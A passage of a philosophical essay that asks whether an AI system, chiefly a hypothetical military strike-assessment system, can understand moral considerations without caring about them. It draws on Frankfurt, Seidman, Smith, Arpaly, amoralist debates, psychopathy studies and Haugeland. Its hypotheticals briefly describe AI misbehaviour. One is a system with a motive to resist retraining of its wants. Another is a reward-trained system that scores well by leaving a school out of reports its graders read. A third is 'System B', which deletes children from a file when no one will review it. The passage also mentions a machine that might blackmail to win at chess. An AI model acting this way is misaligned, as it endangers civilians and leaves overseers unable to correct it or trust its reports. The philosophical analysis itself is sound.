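A machine that cared in this way would have to keep track of its own priorities, endorse some of them and maintain those. Suppose a headquarters tells its assessment system on Monday to protect civilians, and the instruction has less and less influence on the system during the week as thousands of messages about fuel and weather pile up. If civilians mattered to the system, it would notice this change and correct it before an operator repeated the instruction. A system that acts on whatever influences it most at the moment is more like Frankfurt's animals.

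The priority could still count as caring even if the machine's developers had put it there. Frankfurt holds that people are responsible for the parts of their character they now stand behind, whatever caused them, and a similar point seems to apply to caring. But on his account, a system that wants to go on wanting something has a motive to resist anyone who tries to train that want away. This resistance may be welcome if the system wants children to live, but dangerous if it wants the wrong thing.

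### Caring as emotional vulnerability

A guardian might want the child in his charge to thrive, and be determined to go on wanting it, yet feel nothing when she falls ill or recovers. He may meet Frankfurt's conditions, but many people would doubt that he cares about her. Frankfurt himself had earlier written, in *The importance of what we care about* (1982), that people who care about something make themselves vulnerable to losses when it does badly and open to benefits when it does well.

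David Shoemaker, in *Caring, Identification, and Agency* (2003), treats this vulnerability as emotional. Wonderly, in *On Being Attached* (2016), quotes his description of the "emotional ups and downs" that follow the fortunes of whatever a person cares about. According to Agnieszka Jaworska, whom Wonderly also quotes, someone who cares about a thing typically wants to help it, and feels joy when it flourishes, frustration at its misfortunes and anger at people who heedlessly cause them. Jaworska takes caring to be a structured combination of such emotions and desires that unfolds reliably over time. The commuter's pang is not part of such a pattern if he would feel no relief on learning that the children had survived.

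The emotions must also depend on how the *other* is doing. Wonderly imagines Olivia, who is obsessed with her co-worker Tim. She becomes depressed when she doesn't see him, and she sabotages his application to a distant college because she needs him nearby. Wonderly denies that Olivia cares about Tim, because her moods depend on his presence and not on how his life is going. In another of Wonderly's examples, a man seldom speaks to his sister in Alaska and gets on well without her, but he cares about her because her troubles would upset him for her sake.

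A machine that cared in this way would need internal states that changed with the children's prospects and functioned like fear, relief and regret. When a new satellite image showed that the school had closed, the state driving its search for another plan would subside. If the children turned out to have moved next door, a different state would take over. Philosophers also disagree about whether such states must involve feeling. Todd May (2024), in *Care and vulnerability*, treats a sense of loss as one of two basic characteristics of care, but asks whether someone could care without it. *Five Theses About Caring* argues that care is not an emotion and can't be reduced to belief or desire. It also holds that animals can care, which Frankfurt's account seems to rule out.

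### Caring as a way of deliberating

Two analysts notice a set of swings in the same image. One sees them as clutter around the target, while the other sees them as a reason to stop and check. Jeffrey Seidman (2008), in *Caring and the Boundary-Driven Structure of Practical Deliberation*, accepts that caring involves emotions like those Jaworska describes, but adds that it also shapes thought in competent adults, who tend to treat facts about what they care about as reasons for action.

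People who care about something also tend not to consider options that conflict with it. Seidman imagines caring about the survival of Tibetan culture but believing he can do nothing for it. While looking for work, he comes across a job at a public relations firm that defends China's policy in Tibet. He leaves the job off his list instead of counting Tibet as a drawback and comparing the job with other offers. Seidman argues that if he had no tendency at all to leave it off, that would be conclusive evidence that he didn't care about Tibet.

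Such boundaries can shift, but the more deeply people care about something, the weightier the new information must be before they reconsider what to do. Seidman would change his route to San Francisco on hearing of a traffic jam. He would reluctantly reconsider attending a lecture he cares about if it clashed with his last chance to collect his family's airline tickets. But he would not reconsider repaying his brother merely because it meant giving up a holiday.

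A strike planner that cared in this way would begin with plans that spared the school. It would consider a plan that killed the children only for very strong reasons, for example if the launcher were about to fire on a city. A rule that deletes every plan to strike within 300 metres of a mapped school would be a poor imitation of this caring, because it would permit an attack on a bus stop crowded with pupils and forbid one on a ruin still marked on the map as a school.

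It is less clear that a machine that considers every option must be indifferent. Seidman offers two defences of leaving options out. If good deliberation means maximising a single quantity, ruling options out is a useful shortcut for people, who can attend to only a few possibilities. A computer that can compare a million plans in a second has less need of the shortcut. It might consider killing the children and reject it every time. If values don't share a common scale, as Seidman believes, ruling options out is part of what makes deliberation reasonable, and the computer's thoroughness would be a defect. His claim that caring always involves a tendency to rule options out is therefore more convincing about people than about machines.

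### Weights, rewards and personal stakes

Targeting software can assign a numerical value to children's lives. Suppose a program values an attack at 50 points and subtracts 2 points for each child it expects the attack to kill. Another plan is worth 30 points and endangers nobody. There is a 10% chance that a school missing from the database stands beside the target, with forty children inside. If the school is there, the attack would kill all forty and be worth 50 − (2 × 40) = −30 points. The program can check for the school without losing any points.

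If the program counts the deaths it should expect, attacking without checking is worth 50 − (0.1 × 80) = 42 points. If it checks first, it will attack in the nine cases out of ten where there is no school and switch to the safer plan in the other, for an average of (0.9 × 50) + (0.1 × 30) = 48 points. Checking therefore gains 6 points. But if the program subtracts points only for children in the database, attacking without checking scores 50 while checking first still averages 48, so the program does better by its own measure if it never looks for the school.

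Both versions give a child's life the same weight, but only one checks whether children are there. A weight alone therefore shows little about what matters to a system, because it may apply only to entries in a file. Even the version that checks does not satisfy the accounts above, since nothing in it sustains the weight or resists a technician who changes the 2 to a 0. Someone who thinks caring is just understanding that guides action might still call this version a crude beginning of caring.

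Rewards raise a similar problem. The officer who wants another plan because he fears an inquiry would lose interest in the school if he knew that no inquiry could follow. Wonderly discusses a related case from the philosopher Bennett Helm, who in *Freedom of the Heart* gives emotions a central role in determining what people value. Helm allows that someone can care about a pitcher only for holding and pouring water, so a chip in the glaze doesn't bother them. In the same way, the officer cares about the school only as a possible source of trouble, so its bombing wouldn't bother him if nobody could trace it to him.

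It doesn't follow that a system trained by reward can care only about reward. Parents praise a child for sharing her toys, and she may end up wanting praise, or wanting her friends to have a turn. During training, both outcomes can look alike. They come apart when the system can get a high score without protecting anyone, for instance by leaving the school out of the report its graders will read. (Some philosophers define desire itself in terms of learning from reward, which bears on whether a system without feelings could care.)

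Having something at stake oneself is also different from caring. Olivia has a great deal at stake in her dealings with Tim but doesn't care about him. A machine that suffered whenever a strike went wrong would have a welfare of its own, but it might want only to avoid the suffering, and be just as content if someone disconnected the part that registers these failures as it would be if the strikes stopped going wrong.

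### Wanting to do what is right

A system could also be built to do whatever is morally right. However, the philosopher Michael Smith thinks there is something wrong with a person whose only basic moral motive is to do whatever is right. He argues this in *The Moral Problem* (1994) as part of a defence of internalism, the view that sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation.

Smith starts from the fact that a good person's motives reliably follow her moral judgements. If an argument convinces her that she has been supporting the wrong party, she becomes inclined to vote for the other one. Internalists can explain this by a connection between judgement and motive. Smith thinks externalists have to credit her with a basic desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Her concern for the people the new party would help would then derive from that desire. She would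 want them helped because helping them is right, much as someone wants a ticket because it gets them into the theatre.

According to Smith, good people care directly about their friends, about honesty and about strangers in trouble. He calls it a fetish to have only one basic concern, doing right. He draws on Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man saves her because she is his wife *and* because morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, he has had "one thought too many", since she might have hoped that the first thought would be enough.

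Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replies that a desire to do right can produce direct concern without turning people into means. A woman might begin visiting a lonely neighbour because she thinks she ought to, and come to care about him for his own sake. Hallvard Lillehammer defends the desire itself, which can be admirable when other motives fail. A soldier who has lost friends that week may have no sympathy left for the villagers he encounters. If he holds his fire because shooting them would be wrong, it seems harsh to accuse him of a fetish.

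These replies show that a desire to do right can belong to a good character, but not that it is the same as caring about the villagers. The difference would matter in a system that someone might mislead. If an official persuaded it that children on the enemy's side don't count, a system that wanted only to do right would stop protecting them. One that cared about the children would have another motive to hesitate. But a system that cared directly about the children it could see might neglect those it couldn't, and a desire to do right could correct that.

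### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, direct concern guides Huck better than his moral judgement does. Huck, a white boy from a slave-owning town, travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim means stealing from Jim's owner, a woman who never did Huck any harm. His conscience troubles him so badly that he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he finds he can't do it and tells them the man is white. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

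In "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), Jonathan Bennett describes Huck's situation as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck has arguments for obeying his conscience and only feelings against it, and he acts on the feelings. Bennett thinks people should sometimes check their principles against their sympathies, though he doesn't regard sympathy as infallible.

Nomy Arpaly thinks Bennett gives Huck too little credit. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she argues that Huck's time on the raft has changed how he sees Jim. He has talked with Jim about his hopes and fears, and has come to perceive him as a person like himself, although he never puts it that way. Jim's humanity makes it right to help him, and it also moves Huck to do so. Huck therefore acts for a good moral reason while believing he is doing wrong.

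The two readings predict different behaviour. If Huck merely couldn't bear to see Jim's face fall, he would be relieved if somebody else caught Jim ten miles away, but if Jim mattered to him, he would want to get him back. Later in the novel, Huck learns that Jim has been sold and writes a letter telling Jim's owner where he is. He then tears it up and resolves to free Jim, saying, "All right, then, I'll go to hell." This supports Arpaly. It also brings Huck closer to Frankfurt's kind of caring, because he now stands behind the concern he had earlier treated as a weakness.

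If Arpaly is right, what someone calls right or wrong is a poor guide to what matters to them. The same could be true of a language model, whose moral vocabulary comes from its training much as Huck's came from his town. Suppose developers train a model to state that lawful strikes raise no moral objection. The model might write this in every report and still keep proposing plans that spare the school. Those plans would then be better evidence of what matters to it than what it says about lawful strikes.

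### Signs that something matters

None of the accounts makes caring directly visible, but they suggest what to look for:

- **Noticing unprompted.** The agent picks out the consideration when nobody has asked about it, including in places where it would be easy to miss.
- **Accepting a cost.** It gives the consideration weight even when this means losing time, approval or progress on its assigned task.
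- **Holding steady.** It keeps to the consideration when someone leans on it, and when it has good grounds to believe that nobody is watching. An order to hurry is pressure, whereas proof that the school has closed is a reason to change its mind.
- **Looking for alternatives.** It tries to find an option that avoids the harm, instead of recording the harm and moving on.
- **Changing after a failure.** If it misses something, it looks for similar mistakes and alters how it works.

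Imagine two strike-assessment systems, A and B. Both write exactly what the system in the original strike example wrote about the school. They have the same access to maps, images and the planning staff, and the same authority to delay a report. Over the next month, they behave as follows.

| Situation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| The next target has no school on the map, but buses stop there every weekday at three | Asks for more images and finds that pupils change buses there | Reports no school nearby |
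| Further checks would make the report late and lower the system's performance score | Finishes the checks and explains the delay | Sends the report on time |
| An officer tells the system to leave out the children, and no one will review the file | Keeps them in and tells the officer why | Leaves them out |
| The staff ask only whether the strike would destroy the launcher | Answers, and suggests attacking when the launcher moves to open ground | Answers yes |
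| A strike injures children in a clinic that both systems missed | Rechecks its pending reports for unlisted clinics and starts consulting hospital records | Writes a regretful summary and continues as before |

From this record, one could reasonably say that children's lives matter more to A than to B, if they matter to either. Nothing in the original reports suggested this, and B's regretful summary might even read better than anything A wrote.

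A's conduct could have other explanations. Its developers may have trained it on cases involving schools, buses and clinics, in which case it might do nothing for children sheltering in a factory. It might also be avoiding blame. Testers could check this with a case in which A could endanger people without being blamed. For example, an official database might list a building as empty, and nobody would fault A for relying on it, but a faint heat signature might suggest that people are inside. A system concerned with blame could ignore the heat signature, while one concerned with the people would investigate it. Concern for the children is harder to separate from a general wish to do right, because both would usually lead A to investigate. The two might lead A to act differently if the staff gave it a plausible but bad argument that these children didn't count.

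B had the same tools as A, so its failure to look for pupils at the bus stop is some evidence about what mattered to it. It would be no evidence if B could only answer questions and had no way to request images. B also deleted the children from a file when an officer asked. One such lapse might be weakness, which people who care also show, as Huck did when he set out in the canoe to turn Jim in. B's record counts against it because in a month B never did anything for a child that its instructions didn't already require.

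## Whether people can understand morality and not care

Philosophers have long argued about whether a person could understand morality and be as indifferent to it as System B seemed to be. They call this imagined person an amoralist, someone who sincerely judges some acts right and others wrong but is not moved by these judgements at all. Psychologists and neurologists have studied real people who seem to come close, chiefly psychopaths and patients with damage to the front of the brain.

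### The amoralist

Internalists believe that, necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it, at least to some degree. Externalists deny that the connection is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes several externalist explanations of why moral judgements reliably motivate most people, including sympathy and a wish to be able to justify one's conduct from an impartial standpoint. On the externalist view, a person with no such attitudes could sincerely judge that she ought to do something and have no motivation to do it.

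On Hills's account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can conclude for herself that it is wrong. That conclusion is a moral judgement, so internalism bears on understanding too. But the motivation internalism requires can be very weak. An officer who thinks a strike is wrong but orders it out of ambition isn't a counterexample if the thought made him briefly reluctant. Internalism therefore allows that people can understand moral considerations and hardly care about them, and rules out only people who understand them and aren't moved at all.

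In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), David Brink uses the amoralist to argue against internalism. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If internalism is true, nobody could possibly make a sincere moral judgement and be entirely unmoved by it.
2. We can imagine such a person without contradiction. She agrees that it would be wrong to betray a friend, knows why, and asks what that is to her.
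3. If we can imagine her without contradiction, she is possible.
4. So internalism is false.

The history of philosophy gives the second premise some support, since many philosophers have tried to answer the sceptic who asks, "Why be moral?" If internalism is true, a sceptic who accepts that betrayal is wrong but claims to be unmoved by this is confused, and her question hardly deserves their effort. The third premise is less secure. Someone might think they can imagine a largest prime number when they are only imagining a mathematician who announces one. Internalists suspect that we are making the same mistake here, and perhaps imagining only a woman who *says* that betrayal is wrong.

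Richard Hare developed this reply, arguing that the amoralist uses moral words as if they were in inverted commas, so that "wrong" means "what people call wrong". A criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence may use the word in this sense when he tells the judge that what he did was wrong. The anthropologist who could predict the aliens' moral verdicts without sharing them was using moral words in the same way.

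Externalists can change the example to rule out this interpretation. Suppose everyone in a woman's country approves of bombing enemy villages. She concludes from what happens to the villagers that the bombing is wrong, and her argument persuades two dinner guests. But she has no inclination to do anything about it, even vote against it. She can't be using "wrong" to report what people around her call wrong, because none of them called the bombing wrong before she argued that it was.

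Michael Smith gives another reply in *The Moral Problem*. He imagines someone blind from birth who wears a device that lets her feel the colours of things on her skin. She calls tomatoes red as reliably as anyone else. People disagree about whether she has fully grasped what "red" means, and her accuracy in using the word doesn't settle the question. Similarly, the dinner guest's skill in moral argument doesn't show whether she makes real moral judgements.

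Ordinary opinion may favour the internalists. Jesse Prinz cites a study in which people read about a man who smokes marijuana without guilt and has nothing against others who smoke it, but says it is morally wrong. Most concluded that he didn't really believe it was wrong. But this shows only how people use the phrase "thinks it wrong", and the smoker's behaviour also gives them reason to doubt his sincerity.

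### Depression and Smith's weaker claim

A volunteer at a refugee charity becomes severely depressed. She still believes that she ought to answer a family's letter, can explain why, and would correct a colleague who said it didn't matter. Yet the letter lies on her table for a week, and she feels no motivation to answer it. It would be strange to say that she stopped understanding the word "ought" when she fell ill, or that she is insincere.

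Smith's version of internalism allows for this, because he claims only that someone who judges an act right is motivated to do it *in so far as she is practically rational*. He thinks that judging an act right means judging that we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational. Someone who believes this about an act but has no desire to do it has incoherent attitudes, which depression or weakness of will can cause. Russ Shafer-Landau treats similar exceptions as evidence for externalism, so internalists and externalists disagree partly about terminology.

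Adina Roskies objects that Smith's claim may be empty. If being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, then it is true by definition that rational people want this, and it is as true of choosing a savings account as of saving a life. To avoid this, Smith needs an account of rationality that doesn't already include the motivation. Even if he has one, he has conceded that a person can judge a strike to be wrong and be unmoved. He calls such a person irrational, whereas an externalist would say that she may simply have different desires.

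The volunteer is a better example of judgement without motivation than of judgement without caring. Depressed people often feel terrible about what they can't bring themselves to do. If she is ashamed of the unanswered letter and would be glad to hear that someone else had helped the family, then on the emotional accounts of caring she still cares about them, even though she may do nothing to help.

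The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a woman who has worked for twenty years to help the sick and the poor. She decides that she has done enough and, though she isn't ill, is no longer moved to help. She still believes that she ought to. Some internalists respond by further loosening the connection between moral judgement and motivation. Under deferred internalism, her belief counts as a moral judgement because related judgements, such as her own earlier ones, did move her. Jon Tresan considers a communal version, which requires only that beliefs of this kind move people in her community. An individual could then make real moral judgements without ever being moved by them. Language models learnt their moral vocabulary from people who are moved by such beliefs, but this probably doesn't make a model a member of their community.

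### Do psychopaths know what is wrong?

Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with a checklist of twenty traits. Some are emotional or interpersonal, such as lack of remorse, shallow feelings and manipulativeness, and others are behavioural, such as impulsiveness and juvenile crime. The usual threshold is a score of 30 out of 40. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose work shaped the modern diagnosis, compared the condition to colour-blindness. He thought his patients could repeat moral words without grasping what the words were about. If Cleckley was right, psychopaths don't understand morality, so they aren't an example of people who understand it without caring.

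The best-known evidence for his view comes from an experiment that Robert Blair published in 1995, using a task designed for children. Even three-year-olds tend to treat moral rules differently from conventional ones. They think talking in class without raising a hand would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting another child would be wrong whatever the teacher said. Blair presented both kinds of cases to ten psychopaths held in psychiatric institutions and found them less likely than the comparison group to make the distinction. To his surprise, they were too strict, treating talking in class as wrong even with the teacher's permission.

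David Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, gives reasons for caution. Only six of the ten men failed the task. Detained men have an incentive to seem strict about rules, and pathological lying is on the checklist. Sackris also reports that all later attempts to replicate the result have failed. This is slightly overstated, because adolescent offenders with high psychopathy scores have drawn a weaker distinction when asked to imagine that the rule no longer applied, though not under normal rules.

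In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) asked 109 imprisoned offenders to sort a list of acts into moral wrongs and breaches of convention. They told the offenders that exactly half the acts belonged in each group, so that calling everything a moral wrong would no longer make a good impression. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts.

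This undermines Blair's conclusion, but *Psychopaths and blame* argues that the new format also made the task easier. An offender who knows how many acts belong in each group can infer many of the answers from how other people talk. Intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in performance, as one would expect if people were inferring the answers this way. Offenders who scored high on the emotional part of the checklist also did somewhat worse. So some of those who passed may have been like the anthropologist, able to say which acts other people regard as moral wrongs.

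### Harder cases

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave adults dilemmas that have no standard answer. They compared 14 psychopaths and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre with 35 men from outside it. Each man read 21 dilemmas. In some, he could save several people by harming one person at a distance, for example by flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley. In others, he would have to harm the person with his own hands, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. All three groups accepted harm at a distance more often than harm by hand, and the groups did not differ significantly. They also gave similar answers when asked how important it was to keep promises or not to steal.

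Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths can tell right from wrong but don't care about it. Their evidence that the men could tell right from wrong is fairly good, but with only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between groups. In four of the eleven dilemmas about harming one person to benefit others, the psychopaths said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other groups. Another limitation is that the question was "Would you do it?", and people can choose to do something they think is wrong.

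The evidence that the psychopaths didn't care is weaker, since the experiment did not measure concern for anyone. Their crimes aren't enough to show it, because the other offenders had committed similar ones. Of those offenders, 35% had committed murder, compared with 29% of the psychopaths. During a stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other men but not in the psychopaths. But that test makes people perform in front of an audience, so a flat response shows only that a man isn't worried about himself. The remaining evidence is the diagnosis, which already includes a lack of remorse and empathy.

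Later reviews mostly agree that psychopaths' moral judgement is close to normal. A meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (2016; in print 2018), found only a small association between psychopathic traits and differences in moral judgement. According to Sackris, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research in 2020 and concluded that clinically diagnosed psychopaths appear to be as capable of moral judgement as other people.

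Averages of this kind can hide differences, though. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021), separate components of psychopathy push moral decisions in opposite directions, so a total score may show little effect because the components cancel out. Researchers who looked at particular kinds of case have found some differences:

- **Accidents.** Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 20 psychopathic prisoners with 25 others. The psychopaths were more inclined to think it permissible when someone harmed another person by accident. The two groups judged deliberate harm alike.
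- **Fear.** *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) found that members of the public with strong psychopathic traits judged it more acceptable to frighten people. The paper argues that standard dilemmas miss this because they test abstract principles, which people can apply without any feeling for the victim's distress.
- **Society's standards.** *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a study that asked some people whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. Its results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

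These differences suggest that psychopaths understand a moral consideration slightly less well when it consists mostly of another person's feelings. Someone who is rarely afraid may have a poor idea of how bad terror is, much as the woman who could feel no pain might misjudge an unfamiliar pain.

Other studies come closer to finding people who understand morality but care little about it. Gay, Vitacco and colleagues, in *Relations among psychopathy, moral competence, and moral intuitions*, surveyed 121 students and 205 other residents. Those with higher psychopathy scores were less concerned about preventing harm and promoting justice, but no worse at telling moral decisions from immoral ones. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) asked 102 students, for each dilemma, whether it was acceptable to sacrifice someone and whether they would do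 it. Students with stronger psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to find it acceptable. However, few of the people in these studies would qualify as psychopaths, and they may not act in a real emergency as they said they would in an imaginary one.

Bulbul (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, concludes from such evidence that psychopaths have an insensitivity of the will, not moral blindness. Sackris doubts that a person could be morally blind in Cleckley's sense, because studies have linked moral judgement to many parts of the brain, all of which have other functions too. No single fault would therefore disable moral judgement and leave the rest of a person's reasoning intact. He also argues that if psychopaths' emotions were too weak to motivate them morally, they should have trouble choosing food or clothes. But a person can be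 indifferent to other people without having weak emotions in general. Someone can want money badly and feel nothing for the person he robs, just as he can love music and be bored by football, and neither requires a dedicated part of the brain.

### Elliot and "acquired sociopathy"

Some people have weak emotions in general, and they have the trouble Sackris predicts. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a businessman he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a brain tumour and the operation to remove it. Elliot was still intelligent and could think of sensible ways to handle a social problem, but he told Damasio that even then he wouldn't know what to do. He felt very little, took foolish risks and sometimes could not choose a date for an appointment. Damasio thought Elliot reasoned so coldly that he could not give different options different values, and so struggled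 to choose between them.

Roskies argued that patients like Elliot, who have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, are a "walking counterexample" to internalism. They reason normally about moral questions and reach the same verdicts as other people, but often don't act accordingly, a condition neurologists call "acquired sociopathy". Emotionally charged pictures make other people sweat slightly more, but don't have this effect on these patients. Roskies takes this as a sign that they lack the motivation that normally comes with moral judgement.

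Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine reply that the patients may not have moral concepts at all, that they may use moral words only in inverted commas, or that their judgements may in fact motivate them. These can't all be true of the same judgement, but any one of them would be enough to defend internalism. The last seems the most promising. Sweating measures emotional arousal, and a calm person can still have a motive. A judgement can also motivate people who don't reliably act on it, as when smokers try to quit and fail. People who suffer this damage as adults are not usually violent, which could be because their moral judgements still restrain them or because old habits do.

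Roskies's claim that the patients judge normally also needs qualifying. Such patients were more willing than others to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge in the research that Cima and colleagues wanted to compare with their own. And Elliot's difficulties went far beyond morality. He couldn't settle on an appointment either, so his judgements of every kind had much less influence on what he did. Roskies has acknowledged that nobody has yet done the best-designed tests.

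The age at which the damage occurs seems to matter a lot. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered similar injuries before they were sixteen months old. Both behaved far worse than patients injured as adults and also reasoned poorly about moral questions. Perhaps people need normal emotions to acquire moral understanding, but can keep most of it if they lose those emotions later. Two patients are too few to establish this, and early brain damage could interfere with learning in other ways.

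### Are all AIs psychopaths?

"All AIs are psychopaths" began as a newspaper headline. In *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, Elina Nerantzi (2025) examines what the comparison means and what it implies for the law. She compares AI agents built to choose whatever action best achieves the goals people have given them with psychopaths who are callous and manipulative but not impulsive or violent. Such psychopaths may do well in business.

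According to Nerantzi, psychopaths and AI systems both lack moral emotions and are skilled at choosing means to an end. Moral emotions, such as guilt, shame and compassion, concern the interests of other people or of society. Empathy is closely related and has several parts. A nurse who empathises with a frightened patient recognises the fear, feels some of it herself and wants to help. Psychopaths are often good at recognising what others feel, which helps them to manipulate people, and software can detect anger in a customer's voice, but neither shares the feeling. Both can therefore pursue a goal without the scruples that would hold most people back. For example, a machine whose only goal is to win at chess might blackmail its opponent if it could.

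Nerantzi emphasises that the resemblance has different causes in psychopaths and AI agents. A psychopath is a conscious human being who could in principle have felt compassion. She thinks AI agents lack moral emotions for the more basic reason that they cannot feel anything. They also pursue goals that somebody else has set and that they can't reconsider.

This last difference weakens the comparison more than she allows. Nerantzi describes both as rational calculators of their own interest. But a psychopath who cheats a client wants the money for himself, while a delivery program that sends vans speeding past a school to save its owner time gains nothing. Her account of psychopaths also relies on older evidence. She cites Blair's work, in which some psychopaths, when asked why it is wrong to hit a child to make her cry, answered "It's not socially acceptable". Later studies give less reason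 to think that psychopaths understand only this.

Nerantzi doesn't try to settle whether psychopaths or AI agents are responsible for the harm they do. Some writers would excuse psychopaths because they think it is unfair to blame people who can't respond to moral reasons, and that responding to them takes emotion as well as intellect. Others follow T. M. Scanlon, who argues that a person who can't see why injuring someone should count against an act still judges that it doesn't, and that we can blame him for that judgment. The law currently holds psychopaths responsible, while most writers on AI deny that machines are responsible.

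Nerantzi argues that anyone who excuses machines because they lack moral emotions should be ready to excuse psychopaths too. Someone who blames psychopaths could still excuse machines for another reason, such as that punishment means nothing to something that can't suffer. What people decide will also depend on what they think criminal law is for. If verdicts should state who truly deserves blame, the offender's inner life is crucial. If the law's purpose is to make people cooperate, a court might hold an agent responsible because doing so is useful. Learning more about psychopaths' emotions wouldn't tell us which purpose the law should serve.

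### From people to machines

The human cases make it likely that someone can understand a moral consideration well and care about it very little. None of them clearly shows a person who understands fully and doesn't care at all. This is hard to show, because an internalist can count even slight reluctance as caring, and nearly all of these experiments recorded answers to imaginary cases. Psychopathy also comes in degrees, and the people with the least concern for others seem to understand slightly less about fear and accidents.

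The people in these studies also had histories that no AI system shares. The volunteer and Elliot learnt what they knew about morality while they still cared. Psychopaths may never have cared much about others, which makes them the better comparison, but plenty of other things matter to them. A psychopath who is indifferent to his victim's pain still knows what it is like to be hit and doesn't want it to happen to him, so he can work out from his own case what is bad about it for others. This suggests that moral understanding doesn't require much concern for other people, but it can't show that something could acquire moral understanding if nothing had ever mattered to it.

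A language model may be able to learn to reason well about morality even if it has no emotions, although Anderson's two patients, who apparently lacked normal emotions from infancy, never did. The patients had to learn as other children do, from scoldings, quarrels and other people's tears, and a child who isn't affected by these may learn little from them. A language model can learn instead from the many descriptions written by people who were affected by such experiences.

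A system that doesn't care about children also need not behave like a psychopath. Psychopaths are dangerous because they want money, status or excitement and have little concern for others to restrain them. The system that assessed the strike might want none of these things. It could leave the school out of a report because its training rewarded short reports, and an investigator looking for malice or greed would miss that explanation.

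## The argument that understanding already requires caring

Even a psychopath who is indifferent to his victims has other things that matter to him. Some philosophers think that a being can't understand anything unless something matters to it. They would say that if nothing has ever mattered to the system that assessed the strike, it doesn't understand the words "forty children", let alone why the children matter.

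### Why Haugeland thought computers can't read

The philosopher John Haugeland argued that understanding requires caring in a 1979 essay, "Understanding Natural Language". He summed up his view by saying that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Programs of that period had difficulty with sentences such as "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammar and a dictionary don't settle whether "it" is the raincoat or the bathtub, but readers know it is the raincoat because they know what people do with wet coats.

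Stories take more to understand. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* reproduces one of Haugeland's examples, in which a man called Khoja sees the moon at the bottom of a well and tries to fish it out. His hook catches on a rock, and when it comes loose he falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. Readers have to work out that he had seen a reflection.

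Haugeland thought readers also need to care about who they are. Only someone who does can care about guilt, folly or death, he wrote, "and only such a being can read". On this view, Khoja's pride is funny only to readers who could make fools of themselves. Haugeland believed that almost all language depends on such concerns, including ordinary conversation. Applied to the strike, his argument is:

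1. To understand a text about people's lives, a reader must grasp what is at stake in it for them.
2. Only a being with something at stake in its own life can grasp this.
3. A computer has nothing at stake.
4. So a computer doesn't understand a report that a strike would kill forty children.

In later work on Martin Heidegger, Haugeland connected having something at stake with taking responsibility. *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) illustrates this with a biologist who studies cell division. She follows the standards of her discipline and investigates results that don't fit. She must also be ready to find that the standards themselves are wrong, even if this means giving up the work her career and self-image are built on. The headquarters' system has no career to lose or self-image to revise if it wrongly reports that the school is empty.

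### Skilled performance without stakes

In 1979 the failures of computers seemed to support the second premise, but they no longer do. Lemelin reports that ChatGPT correctly identifies the raincoat as the wet thing and explains why the other reading makes little sense. He also cites researchers who concede that language models have beaten the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of similarly ambiguous sentences. In his view, models now appear to meet every condition Haugeland set for understanding language except caring.

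According to Lemelin, the claim that understanding doesn't require caring assumes an *additive* account, on which people and language models share the same abilities and people have something extra, such as a sense of self. He prefers a *transformative* account, on which caring changes the abilities themselves. He takes these terms from Matthew Boyle, who argues that reason makes human perception a different capacity from animal perception, not the same capacity with reason added. Lemelin also rejects the common suggestion that machines might understand by other means, as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. In his view, a commander who reads "forty children" is thinking about children, while a model isn't thinking about anything, because only a being that can take responsibility for getting things right has a world of things to think about.

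Haugeland's premise can be read as a prediction that systems with nothing at stake will misread stories and conversations. The models' success makes that prediction look increasingly bad, and Lemelin doesn't defend it. He defends the premise as a claim about what understanding is. No performance could refute that claim, because he would describe even a perfect one as something other than understanding. But the claim no longer gets the support that computers' failures used to give it.

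Some definitions are better than others, so Sloman's 1985 paper *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* was too quick to dismiss arguments about whether machines "REALLY" understand as arguments about definitions, although he thought an ethical question remained. Whales swim like fish, but biologists had good reasons to stop calling them fish, since whales have lungs and produce milk. Lemelin needs to identify a comparable difference between caring readers and language models, other than the caring itself.

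He mentions a lawsuit in which a mother alleged that a chatbot led her son to kill himself, and he takes the case as an expression of the models' indifference. If she is right, the chatbot was dangerously indifferent to whether its user lived. But it doesn't follow that the chatbot failed to understand what death is, which is the point in dispute.

### Reckoning and judgement

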